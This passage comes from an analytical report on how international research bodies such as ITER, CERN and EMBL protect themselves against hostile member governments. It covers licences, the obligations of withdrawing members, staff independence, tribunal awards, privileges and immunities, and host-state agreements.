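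This arrangement falls between the two positions of 1969. As the Americans wanted, the bodies that do the work can own the results. But a later government cannot revoke the research licence, and the licences continue after a member withdraws, so the other members do not depend on the owner's goodwill. Founders of a project whose members insist on owning their inventions could reasonably copy this arrangement.

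The rules are weaker for technology that a supplier already had. The supplier keeps its earlier patents and trade secrets, and the annex treats confidential information more cautiously than ordinary patents. A licence permits another manufacturer to build a component, but that manufacturer may still lack the drawings, the tooling and the people who know why earlier attempts failed. An organization can reduce this problem by demanding complete technical documentation at each stage of production, while the supplier's government still supports the project.

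### What a departing member leaves behind

Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, a member that withdraws still owes its contribution to the construction cost. If it leaves once the machine is operating, it must also pay its agreed share of the decommissioning cost. The article gives it no right to take back the components it has supplied or to receive compensation for them. This is harsher than Intelsat's rule, which gave departing members a financial settlement.

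The difference makes sense because Intelsat earned revenue from its satellites and could use it to pay a departing member, while ITER is an experiment with nothing to sell, and its used components will be partly radioactive. A right to compensation would let a hostile member damage the project twice, first by leaving and then by demanding money from the remaining members. But a member that is already considering leaving has a reason to deliver slowly if it expects to lose everything it has delivered.

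ITER's facilities will pass to France, which is the host state but not a member, so no member will own the machine at the end. During operation, the ITER Organization has to build up a decommissioning fund. After the experiments finish, it has up to five years to put the facilities into an agreed condition, and then it hands them over to France along with the fund.

CERN's convention covers dissolution in more detail than departure. If the organization dissolves, the state where it has its seat takes charge of the liquidation, unless the members agree otherwise. Any surplus goes to the states that are still members, in proportion to what each has contributed since it joined, so a state that has already left gets nothing. EMBL has much the same rule. States that join CERN late must make a special contribution towards equipment that the earlier members have already paid for, and this reduces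 what those members owe.

These rules give members a reason to stay if the laboratory is worth more than its debts. But closing a laboratory full of specialized and sometimes radioactive machinery is quite likely to cost more than the equipment would sell for. At both CERN and EMBL, the remaining members cover a deficit in proportion to their current contributions, so a state that expects the laboratory to fail has some reason to leave early and let the others pay. ITER's decommissioning rule reduces this incentive by also charging states that leave, at least once the machine is running.

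### Separate modules on the International Space Station

Under the 1998 intergovernmental agreement on the International Space Station, each partner owns the elements it supplies, rather than sharing ownership of the whole station. Each partner also generally registers its elements as its own space objects and keeps jurisdiction over them, much as a country does over its ships. The five partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states that act together.

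This arrangement makes it clear who owns what, and the partners don't have to trust a common manager with their property. It protects the project much less well if a partner leaves. The departing partner keeps its legal rights, even though the others may be unable to run the station without its modules. A joint laboratory would have a similar problem if, say, one country owned the power supply and another the cooling system.

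The International Space Station partners provided for continued use of a departing partner's equipment in one case. Canada supplied the station's robotic arm, and if it withdraws, it must ensure that the United States can continue to use and operate the Canadian equipment. It must hand over the drawings, software, spare parts and tools the Americans need, and the United States must pay adequate compensation if the equipment itself changes hands. The other partners, including Russia, must give at least a year's notice and try to agree on terms before they leave.

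## Staff employed by the organization itself

A joint project also needs people who can build and run its equipment. A government can recall staff on loan from its national institutes, so organizations usually hire their own. CERN also taxes its staff's salaries and pays their pensions. A member government then has little control over a staff member's current job, though it may still influence their next one.

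### Employees and secondees at ITER

Article 7 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* divides the staff into direct employees and people seconded by the members. Seconded staff work at ITER but stay on the payroll of a national employer. The Director-General manages both groups, and the treaty bars them from taking outside instructions. The members, in turn, must not try to influence the staff in their work.

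If an official in Washington told an American engineer at ITER to delay a test, the official would therefore break the treaty whether the engineer was an employee or a secondee. But refusing is riskier for the secondee, who will probably return to the employer that gave the order. That employer can also end the secondment or pass the engineer over for promotion.

Secondees count towards a member's in-kind contribution, so a government that recalls them early still owes the project something. The other members can demand a replacement or money, but neither helps much if the person who left was the only one who understood a particular system. Secondment is still useful because governments can contribute people they already employ, who bring home what they have learned. The organization could sensibly use secondees for work that others could take over and directly employ anyone who would be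 hard to replace.

A hostile member of ITER cannot dismiss an employee, but it can obstruct hiring. The council must agree unanimously on the staff regulations, the main management structure and the size of the staff, so one member can block any increase in posts. It cannot veto individual senior appointments, which go to a weighted vote if the members fail to agree.

### Employees and visitors at CERN

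CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007, updated to September 2016) distinguishes employees from visitors. The employees are either staff members or fellows, and the fellows are graduates on contracts of up to three years. The visitors, whom CERN calls associated members of the personnel, normally belong to a home institution such as a university or national laboratory.

According to Favre, CERN had about 3,200 employees in 2017, including 750 fellows, and about 13,000 associated personnel. These visitors made up four-fifths of the total, but probably a smaller share of the people on site on a given day, because CERN's contracts allow visitors to spend only part of their working year there.

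| | CERN employee | Visitor from a home institution |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the salary | CERN | Usually the home institution |
| Ban on outside instructions | Yes | No |
| Director-General's authority | Over all work for CERN | Administrative, and only on the site |
| Who can end the contract early | Director-General, on listed grounds | Director-General, or the home institution by withdrawing its consent |
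| Who provides social insurance | CERN | Home institution or the visitor |
| Final appeal against CERN's decisions | International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal | The same tribunal |

A government that controls its country's universities could use the home institution's consent to recall its scientists without asking CERN. The scientists' contracts also end if CERN stops collaborating with their home institution, as it did with Russian institutes.

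CERN is less exposed than one might expect from the numbers, because its employees build and operate the research installations, while the visitors mainly use them for experiments. If one country recalled its visitors, the accelerators could keep running, but some experiments might suffer because visitors also help build the detectors and may know them better than anyone else.

### Tax and pensions

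CERN staff pay no national income tax on their CERN salaries. Instead, CERN has levied an internal tax on them since 1 January 2005, under the members' 2004 protocol on privileges and immunities. Without the exemption, the countries where the staff live would collect part of what the other members had contributed, and a hostile government could tax the salaries heavily to drive people away. The internal tax covers only what CERN pays, and staff still follow the rules of their country of residence on other taxes.

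CERN's council approved a pension fund in principle in December 1955, just over a year after the organization came into existence. According to the CERN Pension Fund's *PF Rules and Regulations* (2026), a 1970 agreement with France deals with the exemption of CERN personnel from social security contributions in Switzerland and France. Favre describes CERN's own pensions and health insurance as its employees' only social protection.

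An employee's pension therefore depends on CERN rather than on staying on good terms with a national government. The council sets the contributions and benefits, so the members can still reduce them by acting together. Staff could also lose a great deal if CERN closed without enough money in the fund. Founders who want people to give up national careers should probably set pension money aside from the start, as CERN did, rather than promise to pay pensions out of future budgets.

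EMBL's treaty leaves most of these details to other documents. The Director-General appoints and dismisses staff, with the council's approval for senior posts. Two-thirds of all EMBL members, currently 20 of 29 states, can adopt staff rules. One hostile member therefore cannot block better employment terms, but staff cannot rely on the treaty to stop a large majority from making their terms worse.

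### Whether governments must honour a tribunal's award

Employees of an international organization generally cannot sue it in national courts because it has immunity, so they need another way to challenge a dismissal. Under CERN's 2016 rules, an employee could appeal to the Director-General, who had to consult a three-person board before deciding but did not have to follow its advice. The employee could then take the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which also hears staff disputes from other organizations that have accepted its jurisdiction.

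CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2026) changed the appeal procedure from 1 July 2026. The CERN Staff Association reports that an outside lawyer now chairs the panel, sitting with two CERN colleagues. This should make the internal stage more independent, but the outside tribunal is still the more important protection against a director who has given in to a government.

A tribunal can order compensation, but the money comes from a budget that the member governments control. In 1953, the Secretary-General of the United Nations asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay compensation that the UN's administrative tribunal had awarded in eleven staff cases. Some governments thought the Assembly could refuse, so the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had the right to refuse to pay such awards to staff whose contracts the UN had ended without their consent.

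In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to three, that the UN General Assembly could not refuse to give effect to the tribunal's compensation awards to dismissed staff. Its reasoning depended on the UN's separate legal personality. The Secretary-General signs employment contracts on behalf of the UN, so the UN is the employer and a party to disputes over them before the tribunal. The tribunal's statute made its judgments final, so they bound the UN, including the Assembly as one of its organs.

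Some governments argued that the Assembly could refuse to pay because the UN Charter gave it control of the budget. The judges replied that the power to approve a budget does not include a right to reject debts the organization already owes. Governments also argued that the Assembly could not create a tribunal with power over the Assembly itself. The judges pointed out that national parliaments regularly set up courts whose decisions bind those parliaments.

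A more awkward objection was that the assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had rejected some awards of the League's own tribunal in 1946, while closing the League down. The court found the circumstances too different for the rejection to serve as a precedent, and did not decide whether it had been justified. Staff of a project whose members have decided to close it therefore cannot be quite as sure of being paid what a tribunal awards them as the UN's staff could be in 1954.

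The ruling required the Assembly to pay the existing awards, but it protected compensation better than jobs. The tribunal could order the UN to reverse a dismissal, but the Secretary-General could pay compensation instead. The original 1949 rule allowed this only in exceptional circumstances, if he thought reversal impossible or inadvisable. On 9 December 1953, the day it sent its questions to the court, the Assembly amended the rule. After that, the Secretary-General could choose payment whenever he considered it in the UN's interest, and the tribunal could normally award no more than two years' net base salary.

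The court accepted that the Assembly could abolish the tribunal or allow another body to review its future judgments. According to a later case note, also titled *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, the Assembly changed the tribunal's statute in response to the ruling. An organization that uses an outside tribunal avoids part of this risk because its council cannot rewrite that tribunal's statute. The council could presumably withdraw from the tribunal's jurisdiction, but this would be more conspicuous.

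### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian, headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In May 2000 its member states renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second four-year term, which was due to end on 12 May 2005. In February 2002 the United States criticized his management and asked him to resign. He refused, and in March the United States proposed a no-confidence motion against him in the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for the motion, 5 voted against and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the required two-thirds of all council members.

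The United States then called for a special session of all member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. He took the case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, where the OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political. It also found the dismissal unlawful, because officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if the states that appoint a director could dismiss him at will. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the director had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani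 had answered the American accusations but had not been given such a hearing.

The judgment did not find that the American criticisms were false. The United States had accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale, and the OPCW said some members had doubts about his management even when they renewed his term. Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges accepted that the member states had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, but did not need to decide whether this was a misuse of authority.

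The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his salary and most of his allowances up to May 2005, less any severance he had already received. It added €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and intended to give the money to the OPCW for its work with developing countries.

The award restored most of Bustani's income and probably some of his reputation. It did not return him to office, because he had not requested reinstatement and the OPCW already had a new head. Its members now had a ruling they could use against similar pressure in future. However, the organization had to pay the damages from its common budget, while the government that had demanded the dismissal faced no separate penalty. A government determined to remove a director could find that outcome acceptable.

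### How difficult it should be to remove a director

*Casenote*, a commentary on the case, supports a reasonable counterargument by pointing out that an organization's head has a "dual aspect" and is more than an employee. The members need to trust the person who runs their project. If a council has to keep a director it distrusts for three more years, it may start to withhold money or cooperation.

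EMBL's founders dealt with this by giving the council an express power to dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of all member states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Only 48 of the 98 states that voted or abstained supported removing Bustani, which would not have been enough under a rule like EMBL's. The United States might have lobbied harder if it had needed more votes, but it would have had to persuade many of the states that preferred not to take sides.

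ITER's council needs unanimity to replace the Director-General. This prevents a hostile member from forcing a dismissal, but it also lets one member keep a poor director in office until the term ends. Extending the term also needs unanimity, so a member that dislikes an independent director can wait until the first five years are over and refuse an extension, without having to prove misconduct or pay damages.

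EMBL's rule looks like the better compromise. Founders who copy it should also give the director a hearing before an impartial panel, because a large majority alone might not satisfy the tribunal that decided Bustani's case.

### Pressure that direct employment does not remove

Short contracts are probably the most common weakness. ITER's treaty limits each staff appointment to five years. Under CERN's 2016 rules, most staff members started on fixed-term contracts that could last no more than eight years in total, after which they needed an indefinite contract or had to leave. CERN had good reasons, since its staffing needs vary between projects and it wants to give more young scientists experience. But a physicist who expects to need a job at home in two years has a reason not to annoy the government or institute that might provide it. A tribunal can do little about this caution, because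 it can arise without anyone giving an order that staff could challenge.

Short terms also limit the value of a legal remedy. Bustani had three years left when the OPCW dismissed him, and the tribunal calculated his lost salary for that period. An employee with three months left could expect much less under the same calculation, even if the dismissal was just as unlawful.

Governments also care how many of their citizens the organization employs. ITER must appoint staff on their qualifications while taking into account an adequate distribution of posts in relation to the members' contributions. CERN's Director-General must try to distribute posts fairly among nationals of the member states, provided that candidates are competent. Such rules help maintain political support for the project, but they also give a government an acceptable reason to discuss particular candidates with the director.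 The organization can depend less on any one country by mixing nationalities within each essential team, as well as across the whole staff.

Employees also remain subject to their own country's laws. CERN grants them leave, mostly unpaid, for compulsory military service, so a government that cannot order a CERN engineer home might still be able to conscript one. It could also make it a crime to share certain technical knowledge abroad. Officials have some immunity for their work, but an employee with family and property at home may not want to rely on it. CERN requires its personnel to get the Director-General's permission before answering official requests for information about the organization. This gives them a good excuse to refuse, though they may still face consequences at home.

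Governments can also influence staff through visas and security clearances. An employee needs a passport from the home state and permission to live in the host state, and either government can cause difficulties. Clearances hardly matter at an open laboratory like CERN, but in a project with classified information, the authority that issues a clearance could end someone's job by withdrawing it, even though it is not the employer. The organization could avoid this by vetting its own staff, but members would have to trust that vetting to protect their secrets, and some would probably refuse.

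## Privileges and immunities

A government that cannot give orders to a laboratory's staff may still try to use its courts, police and tax offices against the laboratory. Founders guard against this with privileges and immunities, in which each member promises that its authorities will not take certain actions against the organization. Each member has to implement these promises through its domestic law, so the protection can vary considerably between countries.

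All of ITER's members except the United States set out the organization's privileges and immunities in a separate agreement. According to the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007), that agreement came into force on the same day as the founding treaty. The United States protects ITER under an American statute instead. CERN's equivalent is the *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization for Nuclear Research* (2004).

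### Four kinds of protection

Immunity from jurisdiction (against lawsuits) and immunity from execution (against seizure) are separate because an organization might be willing to let an unpaid supplier sue it but not to let the supplier seize the money in its bank account. Members also promise that the organization's site and files will be inviolable. The fourth protection is exemption from taxes and customs duties, which prevents governments from using taxes to take money that the courts could not seize.

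| Protection | A domestic act it blocks | Exceptions at ITER | Exceptions at CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from jurisdiction | A ministry sues the organization to stop an experiment | Waiver; vehicle accidents and traffic offences; enforcement of arbitration awards | The same, plus counterclaims in a case that CERN started |
| Immunity from execution | A bailiff seizes a bank account or a magnet | Waiver; vehicle accidents; arbitration awards; staff members' debts, collected from their salaries | Waiver; temporary measures after vehicle accidents; staff members' debts, collected from their salaries |
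| Inviolability | Police raid the offices or copy the files | None listed | Officials may assume consent in a fire or similar disaster; no refuge for fugitives |
| Tax and customs exemption | Parliament taxes the site, or customs charges duty on a detector | Utility charges; goods for personal use | Charges for services; goods for personal use |

CERN's protocol protects its property from interference by "executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". The inclusion of legislative action is important for entrenchment, because a parliament that passed a law to nationalize CERN equipment on its territory would be breaking the protocol. ITER's agreement bans requisition, confiscation and expropriation without naming the branches of government, which probably has the same effect. It also bans provisional judicial measures, such as an order freezing an account before a trial.

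CERN's archives are inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them, so a member state's police may not search a contractor's office for CERN documents. It is less clear whether such a clause would also cover the weights of an AI model.

Both organizations may hold money in any currency and spend it freely on their work, so a government should not be able to use exchange controls to block their funds. ITER must give "due regard" to any member's representations about ITER's funds, but only if it can do so without harming its own interests.

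Staff have immunity for their official acts and keep it after they leave. Under both agreements, this immunity applies even in an employee's own country. Russia, for example, should not prosecute a Russian engineer for work that ITER assigned. Other benefits are weaker at home. ITER's agreement exempts staff from military service, but no party has to exempt its own nationals, the people it would be most likely to call up.

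### Gaps in the two agreements

Governments kept some ways to interfere. CERN's customs clause exempts its imports and exports from duties but not from bans. ITER's agreement lifts bans on goods moved for its official work, except bans that are consistent with the host state's safety laws or the members' export-control policies.

CERN's protocol also has a security clause, which says that nothing in the protocol limits a state's right to take precautionary measures for its own security. A state that wants to use this right must, if practicable, approach CERN quickly and agree on how to protect the organization's interests. A government could abuse this clause as easily as its right to withhold information from CERN.

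If that happens, CERN or the state can take the dispute over the protocol to an international tribunal of three arbitrators, whose award is final. If the state does not appoint its arbitrator within two months of being asked, the President of the International Court of Justice can do so. ITER's privileges agreement has no general security exception, but it also has no compulsory arbitration between the organization and its members. The two agreements are hard to rank on this point alone, because a broad exception subject to arbitration may restrain a government more than a narrow exception without it.

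ITER's agreement binds later governments more firmly than CERN's protocol does. It lasts as long as the founding treaty and contains no clause for leaving it separately. Any party to CERN's protocol can denounce it on one year's notice, and the protocol does not require that state to leave CERN. A hostile member could therefore keep its seat and vote on the council while ending CERN's immunities on its territory. The damage would be limited, because CERN's agreements with France and Switzerland are separate and take priority over the protocol if the two conflict.

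### Functional necessity

States have immunity in each other's courts because they are sovereign. An international organization is not sovereign, so its members usually give it only the protection it needs to do its work, a test lawyers call functional necessity. Article 12 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* applies this test by granting the organization such privileges and immunities "as are necessary for the exercise of its functions" in the territory of each member.

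The test gives governments a reason to agree because it does not require them to exempt the organization from the law for every purpose. But it is vague, so a national court may have to decide whether a laboratory needs immunity from, say, a claim over a cancelled catering contract, and judges in seven countries could give different answers. The separate privileges agreement mostly solves this for ITER by replacing the general test with a list. The United States is not bound by that list, so the general test still defines its obligations to ITER under the founding treaty.

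CERN's protocol similarly limits the organization's immunity from lawsuits to "official activities", meaning the activities set out in the CERN convention and the administration that goes with them. If CERN started a profitable business that had nothing to do with research, a court could reasonably refuse it immunity for that business.

### Waiver

An organization can waive its immunity in a particular case, and sometimes must. ITER's treaty requires a waiver if immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not defeat the purpose for which the members granted it. For the organization and its staff, the ITER Council must also find that a waiver would not be contrary to the interests of the organization and its members.

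The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires a unanimous vote to waive immunity. Six of the seven members therefore cannot remove the organization's immunity to please a government that wants to sue it, but a single member can also block a waiver that all the others think justice requires. For example, if a court wanted to try an ITER engineer over a fatal accident at work, the engineer's home government could block the waiver.

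CERN handles staff more simply. Its Director-General can waive the immunity of other officials, and the council decides only for the organization itself and the Director-General. This seems more practical for routine cases, provided the members trust the Director-General to resist pressure from a government that wants to question an employee.

### CERN before 2004

For almost fifty years, CERN had much less protection than ITER has now. It had international status only in its two host states, according to the CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004). Switzerland granted this status in 1955, and France did so after the site extended across the border in 1965. The European Space Agency and the European Southern Observatory already had such status in all their member states.

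The 2004 protocol was meant to extend CERN's status to the rest of its members. Nine of them signed on 18 March 2004, and nine others were preparing to sign. The protocol needed twelve ratifications to come into force, and it binds only states that have accepted it.

CERN built several generations of accelerators without these wider immunities, which suggests that a laboratory can do without them in ordinary member states with friendly governments. Most of CERN's valuable property was in the host states anyway. The CERN Courier gave taxes and travel as the main reasons for the change. Equipment sometimes crossed several borders under a single contract, and each country might tax it. But CERN's experience is weak evidence about a hostile member, because no member seriously tried to seize its property in its early decades.

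CERN also opened the protocol to non-member countries that have cooperation or association agreements with it. Founders of a new project could copy this, because an organization often has equipment or staff in non-member countries.

### Revocation by an American president

ITER's page *Independence* says the organization has privileges and immunities in all seven members' territories. In the United States, these depend on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. The Act covers an organization only if the United States participates in it and the President has designated it by executive order. *Executive Order 13451* (Bush, 2007) designated ITER on 19 November 2007, less than four weeks after its founding treaty came into force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *President Bush Issues Executive Order Designating ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*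 (2007) described the resulting privileges as "limited".

A later president can reverse this without asking Congress. The Act allows the President to withdraw or limit particular privileges in light of the organization's functions, and to revoke the whole designation at any time because the organization has abused its privileges "or for any other reason". If the United States left ITER, the organization would no longer fit the Act's definition, even if nobody revoked the order.

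Presidents have used the power of revocation sparingly, and apparently not as punishment. The U.S. Code lists eleven organizations that lost their designation, the last in 2005. Four lost it in the same order that designated a successor. In 1973, for example, President Nixon's order on Intelsat replaced the designations of the old consortium and its committee. Most of the other seven, such as the United Nations relief agency set up during the Second World War, appear to have closed or finished their work.

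That record is only partly reassuring, because the newest entry in the list dates from January 2017 and so provides little evidence about more recent presidents. Presidents have also used the milder power to limit privileges. The list marks Interpol's privileges as limited and cites three orders about it, from 1983, 1995 and 2009. The Act is still in regular use, and Trump (2026), in *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization*, gave the status to a new body on 16 January 2026.

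Revoking ITER's designation would probably put the United States in breach of the founding treaty, unless another American law gave the organization the protection it needed. ITER could argue that such protection exists, because Bush's order did not reduce any immunities the organization might have from another legal source. It is uncertain whether an American judge would accept the treaty itself as such a source. Revocation would probably do little immediate damage to ITER, whose main assets are in France, but it would do much more to a project with its headquarters or main computers in the United States.

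### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

An organization's protection can shrink even if no president revokes any of it. The 1945 Act gives international organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, which at the time could hardly be sued in American courts. Congress narrowed foreign governments' immunity in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which allows some lawsuits over commercial activity connected with the United States. This left it unclear whether international organizations kept the broader immunity of 1945 or had only the narrower one.

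The case that settled this concerned a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a member of the World Bank Group based in Washington, had lent money for the project on condition that the plant met certain environmental standards. Budha Ismail Jam, other local residents, a local government body and a fishworkers' organization sued the IFC in Washington. They alleged that the IFC had paid out the loan without making sure that the plant met the standards, and that the plant had damaged their environment, health and livelihoods.

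The lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the IFC almost completely immune. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them and held that international organizations have the same immunity that foreign governments have today. SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* gives the vote as seven to one. According to the Federalist Society's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, the majority relied partly on the rule that when a statute refers to a general body of law, courts apply that law as it stands when the question arises. Justice Breyer dissented, giving more weight to the Act's history, purposes and consequences.

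The IFC had warned that the narrower reading would expose organizations to too many lawsuits. According to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *Supreme Court limits immunity of international organizations* (2019), the Court answered that founders could provide for absolute immunity in an organization's charter, as the founders of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund had done. The Court added that some development banks' loans might not count as commercial activity.

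The residents won this point but lost the case. A district court again found the IFC immune in 2020, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). The judges found that the core of the complaint lay in India, where the plant operated and the injuries occurred. They compared the case with an earlier one, in which a traveller bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. Selling the pass was not wrongful in itself, and the judges thought the same of the IFC's decision in Washington to pay out the loan. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's later page on *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

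The 2021 ruling removes only part of a joint laboratory's risk of being sued in the United States. An American company that made and delivered equipment there and was not paid would have a much stronger connection with the country than the residents of Gujarat had. Unless its contract had an arbitration clause, the company might be able to sue ITER in an American court, even though a Japanese supplier could not sue in Japan without a waiver of immunity.

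The ruling also shows the risk of defining immunity by reference to another law. Congress passed the 1976 Act to deal with foreign states, but the ruling established 43 years later that it had also reduced the protection of international organizations. Founders who want stable immunity should define it in the treaty rather than tie it to a domestic standard that a parliament may change for unrelated reasons. They would still need each member to give the treaty effect in its own courts.

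### People left without a court

The main objection to immunity is that it can leave injured people and employees with nowhere to bring their claims. EarthRights' *U.S. court erred in upholding ruling* (2021), written from the residents' side, complained that the IFC claimed immunity "no matter how egregious its conduct". The residents might have had claims against the plant's owner in India, but those claims would not have held the IFC accountable for its own supervision of the loan.

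A research laboratory's employees are more likely to have this problem than its neighbours. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, from 1977, but were never on the agency's payroll. A British company supplied them at first, then an Irish one, and from 1982 they also worked through their own companies. In October 1990 the Irish company told them their contracts would end in December.

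The workers sued the agency in Darmstadt, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and its council refused their request for a waiver in December 1992. The German courts dismissed their case. They then complained to the European human rights institutions that Germany had denied them access to a court, which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

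In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It accepted that immunity helps international organizations work properly, without interference from individual governments. But it also examined whether Waite and Kennedy had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. The European Space Agency had an Appeals Board, independent of its management, which could cancel decisions and order compensation for staff. The two men could have argued there that they were staff, and could also have sought damages from the companies that had supplied them to the agency.

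*Beer and Regan v Germany* (2016), a commentary on this case and a parallel one decided the same day, identifies them as the first in which an international human rights court addressed the conflict between immunity and access to a court. The European Commission of Human Rights had examined the complaint first and found no violation by only 17 votes to 15. According to one dissenting opinion, available through Lexploria, the effect on the applicants was disproportionate to the purpose of the immunity.

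The dissenters had a point, because the Appeals Board heard disputes with staff members and the agency did not regard Waite and Kennedy as staff. A claim against a contractor also cannot give somebody a job with the organization. The Court accepted remedies that might have produced some compensation but were not equivalent to a trial against the agency.

### Why a project needs its own remedies

Under the Court's test, an organization that provides no remedy at all risks losing its immunity. The convention binds the state whose courts grant the immunity, in this case Germany. If a German court dismisses a claim and the claimant has no other remedy, Germany may be violating the convention, which gives the judge a reason to hear the case despite the immunity. The organization would not lose its immunity automatically, because the availability of another remedy is one factor in a wider judgment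 about proportionality. The risk is still serious for a project in Europe, and France and Switzerland are both parties to the convention.

A hostile government could benefit from such a ruling even if it played no part in the original claim. If a court decides, for instance, that an organization's immunity does not apply to its employees, later claimants can rely on the decision, and the government can encourage them to sue.

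CERN's members reduced this risk in the protocol by requiring the organization to provide remedies. Its written contracts, apart from those with staff, must contain an arbitration clause. It must also provide a way to settle claims for damage it causes and disputes with officials whose immunity it has not waived. Staff disputes must go to an international administrative tribunal. All these procedures must be fair, impartial, timely and binding.

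ITER's rules leave more to the organization. Its privileges agreement allows it to include arbitration clauses in its contracts but does not require them. The council must unanimously approve any waiver of immunity and any arrangement to compensate people for damage outside a contract. A single member could therefore block both, and the injured person would then have a good argument for asking a French court to disregard the immunity.

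Founders could avoid this by creating an independent claims panel in the treaty, with a reserve to pay its awards and no need for the council's approval in each case. The panel should be open to agency workers, visiting researchers and neighbours as well as employees. The organization would have to pay some claims that immunity might have allowed it to avoid, but that seems worthwhile because judges would be more likely to respect its immunity.

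## Host-state agreements

A joint project needs its immunities most in the country where its equipment is located, because the host state has more ways to harm it than any other state. Other members can stop paying or vote against the budget, but the host's police can reach the site in minutes. The project also draws electricity from the host's grid, its foreign staff need the host's permission to live nearby, and its machines may need a licence from the host's regulators. Founders usually try to limit the host's ability to interfere through a host-state agreement.

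The host also tends to benefit most from a joint project, so it is not necessarily the state most likely to turn hostile. Taittinger (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate on CERN, recalled a fellow senator's point that a new accelerator would bring jobs and business to the Jura region. But a friendly host can use its position to get its way. Grammatico-Vidal, then the head legal adviser at France's ITER agency, observed in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that without immunities the host would dominate the other members, which are supposed to be its legal equals.

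### France's separate agreement with ITER

France is not a party to the ITER Agreement, and it was unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could bind France on matters such as immunity from lawsuits. According to Grammatico-Vidal, this was a practical problem because French courts disregard immunities that have not properly become part of French law.

The ITER Organization and France signed a separate headquarters agreement on 7 November 2007. The French parliament approved it in February 2008, and it came into force on 9 April. The text is in the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008). Until then, ITER could not be sure that a French judge would respect its immunities, even though its founding treaty had been in force for more than five months.

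Other organizations have waited longer. France and the European Space Agency signed an agreement on the agency's French installations on 22 March 2023, but the government's bill asking parliament to approve it, *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord entre le Gouvernement* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), is dated 2 December 2025. Founders would do well to have the host agreement in force before they move anything valuable onto the site.

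### What the host promises

On 11 June 1955, CERN signed its first host agreement with Switzerland, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche Nucléaire* (1955). Its first agreement with France followed in 1965, and the two sides revised it in 1972. EMBL has had a headquarters agreement with Germany since 1974 and has separate agreements for its sites in other countries. One of these, EMBL's *Agreement between the Government of the Italian Republic and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory*, covers its research groups at Monterotondo, near Rome.

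| | CERN in Switzerland | ITER in France | EMBL in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by officials | Only with the Director-General's express consent | With consent, which France may presume for agreed inspections, known safety problems and fires | With consent, which Italy may presume in disasters and when prosecuting crimes unrelated to official work |
| Immigration rules for foreign staff | Do not apply | No work or residence permit, but staff need a special French identity card | Do not apply |
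| Electricity and water | No clause | No clause, but an annex to the founding treaty covers site support | Supply on terms at least as good as those for Italian public bodies |
| Law that applies on the site | Swiss law, subject to CERN's agreements | French law in listed fields, such as nuclear safety | Italian law, unless EMBL's agreements provide otherwise |

The Italian exception for crimes covers even ordinary offences, so police who suspect an employee of theft, for example, may enter the laboratory without asking permission. A government that wanted to see the laboratory's files would need only a plausible suspicion of such an offence to send police in, although the files would still be immune from seizure.

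International laboratories often do not own the land or buildings they use. CERN has separate leases with France and Switzerland. Taittinger describes the 1965 French lease as symbolic. That lease added 40 hectares to a Swiss site of the same size, and in 1971 France promised 411 more for a larger accelerator. The French parliament passed a law allowing the government to use an exceptional procedure to obtain the land in time. A less keen government could have delayed the project for years by following the ordinary procedure.

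Italy provides EMBL's premises free of charge but keeps title to the buildings and to the materials it supplies. EMBL alone decides how to run its programme there. The arrangement is a good deal for a laboratory with limited money, but it would leave EMBL in a weak position if Italy wanted the buildings back. Founders who accept free premises should secure the right to use them for as long as the project lasts.

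Protection also has to extend outside the project's own site. CERN's first agreement with France gave it legal status only on the leased land, and the 1972 revision extended that status to the whole country at CERN's request. The ban on officials entering without permission still covered only CERN's buildings, enclosed land and underground installations.

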